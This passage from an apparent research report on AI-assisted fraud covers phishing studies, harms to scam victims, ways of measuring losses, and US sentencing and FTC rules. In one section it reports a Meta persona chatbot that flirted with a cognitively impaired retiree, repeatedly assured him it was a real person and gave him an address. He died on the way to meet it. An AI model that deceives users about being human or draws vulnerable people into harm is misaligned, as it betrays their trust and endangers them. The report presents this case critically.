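Staff with the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of the AI's emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that the model used fewer specific details when it had a long profile to work from. The staff with the most public information may also have been more cautious, although they clicked on the generic emails about as often as their colleagues did.

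Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written emails with four levels of personal detail, from a mention of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. The workers knew the emails were simulated, and they may act differently at work than they said they would.

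Their explanations show that details that fitted someone's job made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious, much as the letter about a nonexistent nursing career did for one Kentucky voter. Personal details may matter more in phishing than in political persuasion because they help make not only the argument but also the sender believable.

### What might make people trust an AI

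Participants in the week-long trial praised the AI for listening and making them feel understood. Gressel and colleagues suggest that its attentiveness and constant engagement explain its lead, but their agent combined several features that might build trust, and they did not test each one separately. Other experiments have varied some of these features, but they mostly measured outcomes other than trust.

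| Feature | Why it might build trust | Closest separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | The partner is there whenever the target wants to talk | Slowing an AI debater and shortening its messages made it less persuasive, but the test did not measure trust or vary the hours it was available |
| Memory | Remembering details suggests that the partner cares | Francia and colleagues varied the details in single emails, not memory over a relationship |
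| Quick validation | Sympathy and approval make the target feel understood | Not varied in these trials |
| Matching tone | The partner seems to be the target's kind of person | Adapting the tone of adverts on Meta did not reliably increase engagement |

People forgave the agent for forgetting a name, which suggests that perfect memory is not essential. But they might have been less forgiving if it had forgotten something important, such as a death in the family.

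The effect of the AI's availability is hard to separate from the effect of people liking it. People may have written more to the AI because they trusted it, or come to trust it because it kept the conversation going. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same agent but making it available to half of them for only an hour a day. Even if the limit reduced compliance from 46% to 18%, the trial would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

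## What happens to the people targeted

The volunteers who texted an AI for a week learned the truth from the researchers and lost no money. Harm to fraud victims often continues long after the messages stop, and some of it comes from people who had no part in the scam.

### A French woman and a fake Brad Pitt

For more than a year, a French interior designer known as Anne believed she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. The scammers used fake social media accounts, WhatsApp messages and AI-generated images, according to *Brad Pitt slams 'awful' AI scammers who faked relationship* (Nolan, 2025). Anne was suspicious at first, but she was not used to social media and said she didn't really understand what was happening to her.

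Her husband wasn't interested in her work, but her new admirer seemed to be. "There are so few men who write to you like that," she told French television, in an interview quoted by the NZ Herald. He proposed marriage, then asked her for €9,000 to get expensive presents from him through customs. He said he couldn't pay because his divorce had frozen his accounts.

Later he said he needed money for kidney treatment. Anne sent €830,000 in all, and her banks approved 18 payments that referred to a supposed kidney operation, according to Bidard's *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks*. The Star's *French woman faces cyberbullying after falling for fake Brad Pitt* (2025) reports that the relationship led her to divorce her husband, but Nolan says only that she was going through a divorce at the time.

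Anne's daughter recognized the scam, but Anne told her she would be sorry when Brad Pitt arrived in person. DailyAI's *Woman scammed out of €800k by an AI deep fake* (2025) reports that when Anne saw news coverage of the real Pitt with his partner in the summer of 2024, the scammers sent her fake news alerts to explain it away, and that someone posing as an FBI agent then offered to help her and took another €5,000. Anne attempted suicide three times. She needed hospital treatment for severe depression, according to Sky News' *French woman faces online mockery after being conned out of £700,000* (2025).

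In January 2025 she told her story on the channel TF1. Thousands of strangers could see the pictures that had helped to deceive her, including selfies of "Pitt" in a hospital bed, and many made fun of her. Netflix France advertised four films in which people could see Pitt "(really) for free", and Toulouse Football Club joked that he would be at its next match. The club apologized, and TF1 withdrew the programme to protect her. She has since filed a complaint against two banks for failing to question the payments.

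AI certainly produced pictures in this case, but none of these reports shows that a language model wrote the messages. Many viewers thought the pictures were obvious fakes, and Anne talked about how well the man wrote. The pictures may have convinced her mainly because she already trusted him.

### Money and debt

Few victims lose as much as Anne. The polling company Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults for *United States of Scams* (2026), and about one in ten said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. The median loss was $500, but the average was $5,578 because a few people lost tens of thousands.

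Small losses can still do a lot of damage. In affected households, 21% of people reported severe financial hardship and another 25% reported moderate hardship. In households earning less than $80,000 a year, the figures were 28% and 30%. Even among people who had recovered all the money, 17% reported severe hardship. One woman living paycheck to paycheck got her money back after three days, but said that three days without it could mean not having a tank of gas to get to work.

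These figures cover scams of every kind, including fake online shops. As far as the victims knew, only 12% of the scams involved AI, but victims often can't tell when it is used.

*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) draws on interviews with 58 people who had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Only one had recovered any money, in a settlement with her bank. A widower called Simon lost $800,000 within a few months to a woman he knew as Emily. He had borrowed $185,000 of it, which he still had to repay.

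Simon also owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax on money he had withdrawn and sent to the scammers. The US tax authorities often treat withdrawals from retirement accounts as income, even if a thief ends up with the money. Since 2018, victims of many common scams have also been unable to deduct their losses. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, emptied her retirement accounts for a man posing as a federal agent and then received an $80,000 tax bill. She sold her home, moved into a one-bedroom apartment and is paying off the debt by selling handmade quilts.

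### Grief for someone who never existed

Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, lost $90,000 to "Donnie", a supposed paratrooper who wrote to her on a dating site. According to the Associated Press' *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (2026), the relationship lasted more than 237 days and 10,449 messages, about 44 a day. When such a relationship ends, the victim loses a daily companion as well as money. Ally Armeson, whose organization has worked with 880 victims, calls the missing partner "a ghost they can't even mourn".

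*Romance Scams*, a paper on brain stimulation as a possible treatment for victims, cites interviews in which most victims found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Most also struggled to separate the criminal from the invented partner, even after learning the truth. Interviews like these provide detail about the grief but don't measure how common it is among victims.

### Shame, isolation and distrust

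Simon was too ashamed to tell most of his family. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, reports that this reaction is common. Victims tend to see the fraud as a personal failure, so they hide it and put off asking for help. Dismissive police officers and bank staff can make this worse.

Some scammers exploit the shame directly. Helen Larn, a disabled British mother, sent about £167,000 over six years to a fictional US serviceman. When her savings ran out, the scammers threatened to release intimate photographs of her and eventually sent them to her daughter, according to Tech Times UK's *Disabled Mum Loses £167,000 After Six-Year Online Romance* (2026).

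Fraud also makes people trust others less. The best evidence in the review is a survey that followed 21,803 people in China over time and found that fraud victims later trusted people in general less. This loss of trust also harms honest strangers. One woman told Gallup that after she lost money to a fraudulent advert, she found the necklace she wanted for her daughter's birthday on another site but was afraid to buy it.

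### Depression, trauma symptoms and suicidal thoughts

*Associations Between Financial Fraud Victimization and Depressive Symptoms, Loneliness, and Suicidality* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,764 Taiwanese people aged 18 to 25, including 839 who had lost money to one of 11 types of fraud in the previous five years. The table combines its results with those of larger studies from the review by Bai and colleagues.

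| People studied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,764 young adults in Taiwan | Suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past month | 6.1% of victims, 2.2% of others |
| The same young adults | Depressive symptoms, from 0 to 30 | Average of 9.8 for victims, 7.4 for others |
| 15,322 middle-aged and older people in China | Depressive symptoms | Higher among victims |
| 4,425 residents of Madrid | Depression, anxiety and quality of life | Worse among victims, whatever the sum lost |
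| Over 22,000 older people in South Korea | Suicide risk | Higher among those exposed to fraud |

Other differences between the groups explained part of the gap in Taiwan. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and self-reported problems with memory and self-control, the gap in depressive symptoms shrank from 2.4 points to about 1. Victims still had about twice the odds of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts (odds ratio 2.09, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.62).

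A survey taken at a single time can't show whether depression or loneliness came before or after the fraud. Fraud may make people depressed, but depression may also affect their judgement, and lonely people may have nobody to ask about a suspicious message. Both could be true of the same person.

There is less evidence about trauma. In interviews, victims of romance scams describe constant worry, intrusive thoughts and difficulty feeling safe again, but these studies don't show how many would be diagnosed with a condition such as post-traumatic stress disorder. In one comparison of 77 people, fraud victims were about as distressed as victims of violent crime.

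Surveys that cover only victims give very different figures depending on who answers. The Police Foundation's *Health impact of fraud* cites a UK survey in which 17.9% reported depression and 15.6% hopelessness as a result of fraud. In a US survey on identity crime, 68% of people who identified themselves as victims had seriously considered self-harm, compared with 14% of those who had contacted the organization running the survey for help. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Scam Victims Have Considered Self-Harm* presents this gap as a sign that professional support works, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

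Bai and colleagues conclude in their review that betrayal and emotional manipulation do more psychological harm than the size of the loss. Several surveys found that the amount lost made little difference, but most people in such surveys lose fairly little. A study in the same review found high rates of depression and anxiety disorders among 72 people with catastrophic losses. Losing a house probably affects someone's mental health a great deal, even if losing £200 or £400 may make little difference.

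### Paying against one's own judgement

"I'm at war with myself," Booth told the Associated Press. Part of her knew that Donnie did not exist, and her friends and family had warned her for months, but she still expected to send him more money.

Booth had largely seen through the manipulation, even though manipulation is usually thought to work by creating false beliefs. Armeson compares victims like her to prisoners in a desert who can see the bars but think the emptiness outside looks worse. Booth herself didn't think another week of hope was worth $500, although someone could argue that it was worth it to her and that she made her own choice. She was angrier at herself than at Donnie, which suggests that she was acting against her own better judgement.

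It is hard to say how common this is. In the UK survey, 14.3% of victims reported feeling out of control, but that could describe their finances or emotions as easily as their decisions. Most of the evidence is what victims say about themselves afterwards, when they may be looking for a way to explain something they regret.

### A death without a fraudster

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs what happened from interviews with his family and the full transcript of the chats.

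Wongbandue had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening, but it was three months away. He came across "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created as a supportive older sister, on Facebook Messenger. His first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typo.

The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. The chatbot flirted from the start, although Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. When it professed feelings beyond "sisterly love", he suggested that they meet first. The chatbot proposed visiting him, and he offered to go to it instead. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It assured him that it was and gave him a New York address and a door code.

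His family tried to stop him. His wife hid his phone, his daughter argued with him, and his son called the police. The police said they could not keep him at home, but they put a tracking device in his jacket. That evening he hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Meta's internal rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings, though no one at Meta wanted Wongbandue to travel and nobody was trying to rob him. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement. Meta declined to comment on the death.

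The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, while beside its picture was a blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Someone in Wongbandue's condition might have missed a clearer label too. But he asked several times whether the persona was real, and his daughter thinks a truthful answer would probably have kept him at home.

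The man was out in the dark with a suitcase because a chatbot posing as a real person had invited him. The chatbot didn't directly cause his fall, since he was unsteady and could have fallen on any walk. But anyone designing a companion chatbot for the general public should expect some users to be confused. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's personas were still proposing dates and claiming to be real.

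### Who is vulnerable

Simon went online after the death of his wife of 43 years. Booth had been through a divorce and a move and had just lost her job when Donnie called her beautiful. This kind of vulnerability depends on what is happening in someone's life, and the same person might have ignored the message a year earlier.

Circumstances can make people vulnerable. Bereavement and divorce leave people wanting company, and lonely people may have nobody around to question a new friend. An illness like Wongbandue's affects judgement. Lack of money can make a doubtful offer hard to refuse. A woman in her sixties who fell for a fake job told Gallup that the scammers had preyed on her desperation.

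In Gallup's survey, people of different ages were about equally likely to have lost money to a scam in 2025, although many people think of scam victims as old. Rates were higher among people with lower incomes, people of colour and people without a bachelor's degree. Age may matter more to what happens afterwards, because retired people have little chance of earning back their savings. Telephone and online surveys may miss people with the most serious memory problems, so they could underestimate the risk to the very old.

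The belief that victims are gullible is harder to test. The 58 people interviewed for the Associated Press investigation included doctors, IT professionals and academics, and one of Gallup's interviewees was studying cybersecurity. These examples show that expertise doesn't fully protect people, although reporters don't choose their interviewees at random.

Education does not consistently predict victimization. Victims in Taiwan were slightly more likely than others to have been to college (89% against 85%), while Gallup found the reverse in the United States. Confidence does not offer much protection either. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), 86% of the 3,110 adults surveyed were confident they could recognize a scam, but 43% had interacted with a scammer in the past year.

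Temperament may affect who falls victim to fraud. Victims in Taiwan reported more trouble controlling their impulses than non-victims did, averaging 14.5 against 13.0 on a scale from 5 to 25. But the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal, and being defrauded may itself make people rate their self-control as worse.

The evidence that people fall for scams because of their circumstances is also limited. It comes mainly from victims' own stories, and many people divorce or lose a job without falling for a scam. But the explanation fits how scammers choose targets. The operation in Syria that used Claude looked for people who had money troubles or were separated from their families, and showed no obvious interest in their intelligence.

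### The second scam

In a recovery scam, the scammer promises to get back money the victim has already lost. Anne paid a fake FBI agent after she discovered the first fraud. Someone contacted Simon and offered, for a fee, to put him in touch with the Secret Service.

OpenAI found a large scam, which it calls Operation "False Witness". The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms. They advertised on social media, and people who responded dealt with invented lawyers, some with stolen or AI-generated photographs. One website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where a real victim might go for help. Its button for filing a complaint led to a Telegram account run by the scammers.

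The supposed lawyers promised not to charge until they had recovered all the money, but then demanded payments anyway, such as a consultation fee, a deposit to activate an account or a 15% "service fee" before the client could receive the recovered funds. They backed up their story with fake bar association cards and sent clients confidentiality agreements meant to discourage them from seeking outside help. The scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation, including requests to write a reply in the style of a lawyer. Their messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

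People who have lost money are good targets for this scam because they have a strong reason to hope that a sympathetic lawyer's offer is genuine. The offer may be the first good news they have had in months, and they may have nowhere else to turn. In Gallup's survey, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of cases, and the police told Simon not to expect his money back.

Repeat victimization is much more common than it would be by chance. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults had lost money to a scam, and 10% had done so more than once. If everyone faced the same risk, and being scammed once did not affect the risk of being scammed again, only about 3% would have been victims more than once. The difference doesn't prove that scammers return to the same people, since some people are more exposed throughout their lives, perhaps because they are poorer or spend more time buying from strangers.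 But deliberate targeting probably accounts for some of it, because the "psychic" mail frauds traded lists of victims and boiler rooms had staff who specialized in getting people to pay again.

### People who lose no money

Most people who deal with a scammer keep their money. In GASA's survey, 43% of adults had interacted with a scammer in the past year but only 9% had lost money or data, so about a third of all adults had interacted with one and lost neither. For most of them this was probably a minor nuisance, such as replying to a wrong-number text, though a few may have spent weeks confiding in a persona.

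There is very little research on people who were deceived by scammers but lost no money. Lin and colleagues counted people as victims only if they had lost money, so anyone who had fallen in love with a scammer but refused to pay was in the comparison group. Gallup also defined scams by financial loss. If people who lost no money suffer too, comparisons like the one in Taiwan underestimate the harm of fraud.

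Constant scam attempts are a burden even when they fail. Gallup found that 41% of Americans receive at least one a day. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes people screening their calls and wondering whether an urgent request from their phone company is real.

Of Gallup's respondents who lived with a victim, 65% said their own mental health or wellbeing had suffered. One young man's mother, who had lost money to a phishing text, now saves her messages for him to check when he comes home from school, and he worries that one day she will decide not to ask.

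### The workers who send the messages

The person writing to a victim may be a captive. Trafficked workers like Koorimannil, who had to pose as "Ella", lose their freedom and have to harm strangers or risk violence themselves.

Evidence about people held in the compounds comes mostly from those who got out, so it may miss those in the worst conditions. Closing a compound does not necessarily end the abuse. Mendoza and colleagues traced Simon's money to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities have since destroyed much of the compound, but many of its operations moved elsewhere.

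Syndicates could eventually have less reason to hold people captive if AI models become cheaper than forced labour. So far, AI has mostly let supervisors demand more conversations from each worker.

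## Measuring and weighing harm across many victims

Multi-victim harm is the harm one campaign does across everyone it affects. Estimating it requires knowing how many people the campaign harmed and how badly. It also requires deciding how to weigh the ruin of a few victims against small losses to thousands of others, and people who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about that.

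### The basic estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

total harm = people reached × share harmed × average harm to each victim

Anthropic published only the number of people the fake dating network reached. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* repeats that figure, at least 25,000 in two weeks, but some of those people may have paid nothing and left after a few messages. If, for example, 2% of them lost an average of $300, then 500 victims lost a total of $150,000.

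Investigators more often start from complaints, but most victims never complain. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, cites research finding that 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. If 24 people complained about the dating network, dividing by 0.048 would give the same 500 victims.

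This correction can greatly overstate financial losses, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. Suppose that 50 of the 500 victims lost $2,100 each and the other 450 lost $100 each, so the total is still $150,000. If 10 of the first group and 14 of the second complain, they report losses of $22,400. Dividing that by the reporting rate of 0.048 gives about $467,000, roughly three times the true total.

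The estimate also depends on whether harm includes lost time, which fraud statistics do not count. The network's personas sent about 2.36 million messages. If users took a minute to read and answer each one, they spent about 39,000 hours corresponding with people who did not exist, or roughly 20 years of full-time work.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a scam has 1,000 victims. One loses $1 million and the others lose $500 each, so the average loss is about $1,500, although nobody lost close to that amount. No survey of 100 of these victims can produce the right average. It has a 90% chance of missing the person who lost $1 million, which would give an average of $500. If it includes that person, the average would be about $10,500.

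Real surveys have a milder form of the same problem, which is why the average loss in Gallup's survey was about 11 times the median. The median avoids the problem, but it is the same whether the worst-hit victim lost $1,000 or $1 million. It should therefore be reported with a second figure, such as the share of total losses that fell on the worst-hit 1% of victims. In the invented scam, one victim in a thousand accounted for two-thirds of the losses.

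National losses are skewed in the same way. Losses that Americans reported to the FTC's database rose nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025, largely because many more people reported losing $100,000 or more. The typical victim's loss may therefore have changed much less. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $600 million in 2020 and $2.4 billion in 2024, according to the FTC.

Ranking harms by the number of people affected can also give a different order than ranking them by money lost. In 2025, the FTC received more reports about impersonation scams than about anything else, with over 1 million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. Investment scams cost people more than twice as much, $7.9 billion, or about half of all reported losses. Scammers most often made contact by text message, but people lost the most money to scammers who reached them through social media.

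### The national figures for 2025

The FBI and the FTC publish national totals. The averages below divide reported losses by the number of reports, some of which involved no loss.

| Reports in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FBI, all internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | about $20,700 |
| FBI, internet fraud only | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | about $39,100 |
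| FBI, complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | about $39,900 |
| FTC, all fraud | 3 million | $15.9 billion | about $5,300 |

HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that people over 60 lost about $7.7 billion of the total reported to the FBI, 37% more than in 2024. Romance scams accounted for nearly $1 billion, according to KSL, and people over 60 lost more than half of that.

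Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals together would count some losses twice, because the FBI's complaint centre is one of nearly 180 sources that contribute to the FTC's database. The FTC's total is still lower than the FBI's, so the agencies must select or classify some cases differently.

GAO, the office that audits the federal government for Congress, recommended a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed with those addressed to it. Without a shared definition, it is hard to tell how much of either agency's total comes from the kind of manipulation used in romance scams. The FBI's total, for example, includes extortion.

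### Correcting for unreported losses

The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion. If victims reported only 4.8% of the money they lost, the right multiplier would be about 21.

Multiplying the FTC's $15.9 billion for 2025 by 7.1 gives $113 billion, and multiplying it by 21 gives $334 billion. The choice of multiplier therefore affects the estimate far more than any year's change in the number of complaints.

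Much of the uncertainty about total losses is probably about how often people with large losses report them. If most of them do, the true total is not so far above the reported one, but if they report as rarely as other victims, it is far larger. The FTC's estimates of 2024 losses among people aged 60 and over range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

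Surveys avoid this problem by including people who never complained to anyone. Gallup's results suggest that about one household in ten lost an average of $5,578, or roughly $560 for every household in the country. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate works out at $1,009 per household. The two figures are fairly close given how different the methods are, but Gallup's average is based on only a few people, and the FBI complaints used for the other estimate cover more than scams.

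### Which losses did AI cause?

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its report for 2025. They made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks both figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million in AI-related losses as a minimum.

The FBI's figure of $893 million very likely understates losses to fraud involving AI. Victims in Gallup's survey thought AI was involved in 12% of scams, and they may have missed other cases. The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, apparently using the same multiplier of 7.1. The multiplier corrects for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without realising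 that AI was involved. The $6.3 billion also overlaps with losses from other types of scam, since the FBI's AI figure includes $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

Some complaints that mention AI may not involve deception by an AI model. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products could make for customers. Someone who bought such a product because of those claims might well mention AI in a complaint.

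The losses that involve AI are larger than the losses AI caused, because some of these scams would have succeeded without it. Suppose a scam compound takes $10 million in a year with AI and would have taken $8 million without it. All $10 million involves AI, but AI caused only $2 million of the loss. All 34 of the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily, so a large share of the money such compounds take may involve AI. The loss AI caused could still be less than $893 million.

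The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about the same as in fraud complaints overall, so there is no sign here that AI makes each loss larger. AI could still increase the number of victims, as it does in the worked example of scam profits. To measure any such increase, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without AI, which is difficult because scammers do not publish their accounts.

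### Two campaigns that each take $2 million

Even perfect figures would not be enough to determine which campaigns are worst. Suppose two campaigns each take $2 million, but Campaign A takes $20 from each of 100,000 people and Campaign B takes $200,000 from each of 10.

A dollar usually matters more to someone who has few of them. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that losing half of one's wealth counts as the same harm whether it means going from $250,000 to $125,000 or from $1,000 to $500. The harm to one person is then:

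harm = ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after)

If everyone starts with $250,000, each of A's victims suffers a harm of ln(250,000 ÷ 249,980), or about 0.00008, for a total of about 8 across 100,000 people. Each of B's victims has $50,000 left and suffers a harm of ln(5), or about 1.61, for a total of about 16 across ten people. B is therefore about twice as bad as A on this scale.

Other common measures rank the campaigns differently:

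| Measure | Campaign A | Campaign B | Which is worse? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Total taken | $2 million | $2 million | Equal |
| Number of victims | 100,000 | 10 | A |
| Median loss per victim | $20 | $200,000 | B |
| Victims who lost over $10,000 | 0 | 10 | B |
| Total harm on the logarithmic scale | about 8 | about 16 | B |

Each of these measures can hide serious harm. A count of victims gives a $20 loss the same weight as a lost home. The median loss among everyone B contacted would be $0 if B had approached even 100 people to find its ten victims. A severity threshold of $10,000 gives a score of zero to a campaign that takes $9,900 from each of 200 people, nearly $2 million in all.

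Scores on the logarithmic scale depend heavily on how much money the victims had. If A's victims had only $125,000 each, the two campaigns would score about the same. If they had $10,000 each, A would score about 200, more than 12 times B's score. This matters for automated scams because automating the conversation makes it cheap enough to profit from people with little money.

A logarithm is also only one possible curve. A steeper curve, which measures harm as the increase in 1 ÷ wealth, makes B five times as bad as A when everyone starts with $250,000. Both curves fail for people who lose everything, because the harm becomes infinite, so one such victim outweighs any number of others. Neither curve includes grief, shame or lost trust, though someone who lost $20 to a supposed lover might have suffered more than someone who lost $2,000 to a fake shop.

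### Harms too small to notice

A well-known argument in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts against the view that A did no serious harm because nobody with $250,000 will miss $20. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. After all thousand have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony. No torturer has made a noticeable difference to anyone, but Parfit thinks they all act very wrongly, because they know that together they are causing great suffering.

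Mass messages can do harm cumulatively. No single fake personal letter noticeably lowers anyone's trust in their post, but after thousands of senders have mailed them, a real letter from an old classmate looks suspicious. A sender who knows that others are doing the same can't excuse the letter by saying it made little difference. The same reasoning may apply to the minutes people spend each day deleting scam texts.

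The main objection is that the tiny harms in Parfit's case add up to agony for each victim, while A's harm is spread over 100,000 people who are each only $20 poorer, and nobody experiences the total. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering does not add up across people. T. M. Scanlon later gave an example that many people find convincing. A technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. It seems right to rescue him however many viewers there are.

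Even if Scanlon's example shows that no number of $20 losses is as bad as one ruined life, stealing $20 from 100,000 people can still be worse than stealing it from one, because the operator has wronged each of them and each has their own complaint. The harms also add up within one person's life more than the objection allows, because different operators target the same people, many of them every day.

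Akbulut and colleagues similarly justify studying minor harms in their experiments by arguing that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. This is plausible, but they measured only the harm to individuals. For a real campaign, it makes sense to report the total loss and the number of people who suffered severely as separate figures, because combining them into a single score hides a decision about how much weight to give each.

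### How US sentencing rules count victims

Judges have to make such trade-offs when they sentence fraudsters. In US federal courts, they use advisory guidelines that convert the facts of a crime into an "offense level", with higher levels leading to longer recommended sentences.

For fraud, the main factor is the money lost. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) contains the table in force since 1 November 2026. A loss of more than $750,000 adds 14 levels, and a loss of more than $2 million adds 16. Campaigns A and B each took exactly $2 million, which does not exceed the upper threshold, so each gets 14. Before November that threshold was $1.5 million, and both would have got 16. The commission raised the thresholds to keep up with inflation.

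The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) allows judges to estimate the loss by multiplying the approximate number of victims by their average loss. This is the same basic estimate, but it covers only financial harm, since emotional distress and damage to reputation do not count towards the loss.

The judge then adds levels for the victims, using only the largest increase that applies:

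| Increase | Condition |
|---:|---|
| 2 levels | At least 10 victims, or mass marketing, or substantial financial hardship to at least one victim |
| 4 levels | Substantial financial hardship to at least 5 victims |
| 6 levels | Substantial financial hardship to at least 25 victims |

A would probably get two levels, because it has 100,000 victims but losing $20 is not a hardship for any of them. B would probably get four, because it took most of what ten people owned. With the loss included, A has 16 levels and B has 18. Until November 2015, the increases depended on the number of victims, with thresholds at 10, 50 and 250, so A would have got the largest increase and B the smallest. The old rule therefore ranked the campaigns by victim count, while the current one is closer to using a severity threshold.

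The current rule adds six levels when 25 or more victims suffer hardship, so a scam that impoverishes 25 people gets the same increase as one that impoverishes 25,000. The rule distinguishes the two scams only by how much money they took.

#### Hardship

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Economic Crime Victims* (2026) lists bankruptcy, the loss of retirement savings and a move to a cheaper home among the signs of substantial hardship. Susan Bivins, the retired nurse who emptied her retirement account and sold her home, would show two of these signs.

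Courts generally judge hardship against each victim's own finances. In *United States v. George* (2020), companies had defrauded nearly 5,000 homeowners. The victims whose hardship was at issue had paid only $1,000 to $3,000 in fees, but they were already struggling with their mortgages, and some lost their homes. The Ninth Circuit upheld the six-level increase.

This approach is fairer than a fixed sum but requires more evidence. In one scam, the sellers took money for container homes they never delivered. According to a Fifth Circuit (2024) opinion, the report prepared for the judge listed 41 victims and losses of about $2.56 million but examined the circumstances of only eight victims. It still recommended the increase that applies when at least 25 people suffer hardship. The Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, has allowed judges to draw conclusions about a group whose members are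 in similar economic circumstances, but not simply to divide the total loss by the number of victims.

#### Who counts as a victim

Under the general definition, a victim is someone who lost money or suffered bodily injury. People who spent weeks confiding in a persona but never paid do not count, however upset they are. People whose bank refunded them can count, since they may have spent time and money getting the refund.

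This could have changed in 2026. In December 2025, the commission published proposals in the Federal Register (2025) to make fraud sentences better reflect the harm to victims. The final amendments left out some ideas, including a new guideline on non-economic harm, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

#### Vulnerable people and mass marketing

A separate rule adds two levels if the offender knew or should have known that a victim was unusually vulnerable, and two more if there were a "large number" of such victims, according to an opinion published by FindLaw. The rule gives no figure, and in another case on FindLaw the only issue on appeal was whether 14 patients counted as a large number.

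The official commentary distinguishes between choosing vulnerable people and reaching them by accident. According to Justia's *Victim-Related Adjustments* (2005), selling a useless cancer cure qualifies for the increase, but selling fraudulent securities by post to the general public does not, even if one buyer happens to be senile.

Automated conversations make this distinction harder to apply. An operator may start by writing to everyone, but some targets will tell the persona about an illness or a bereavement, as users of the fake dating apps did. The operator's records then contain that information even if no human has read it. A court would have to decide whether the operator "should have known", and an operator whose software sorts targets by what they disclose would have a weak defence.

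Mass marketing, for these purposes, means soliciting a large number of people to buy something, enter a contest or invest. Romance-baiting fits because it ends in a fake investment, but a scam that asks for money for a kidney operation fits less clearly. In *United States v. Lacey, Henry*, a mortgage fraud case in which the victims were banks, the offenders used radio adverts to find property sellers and "straw buyers", people who lend their names to a purchase. The Second Circuit held that the increase applies only if the people targeted by the marketing are also in some way victims. By that reasoning, the adverts that drew men into the Indonesian romance scam would count, but adverts that recruit paid accomplices would not.

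### Small harms under the FTC Act

The FTC Act prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1988 in a case against the pest control company Orkin, which had raised the annual fees on about 207,000 contracts that promised a fixed price. The increase brought in more than $7 million over four years, or about $34 per contract. Campaign A took a similar amount from each person, so the harm it caused would very likely count as a substantial injury too.

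The unfairness rule therefore deals with A much more easily than the sentencing rules on hardship do. But under the same policy statement, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough to make a practice unfair, so the rule would be harder to apply to a companion app that only made its users miserable than to one that overcharged them by $34.

### "Significant harm" in the EU's AI Act

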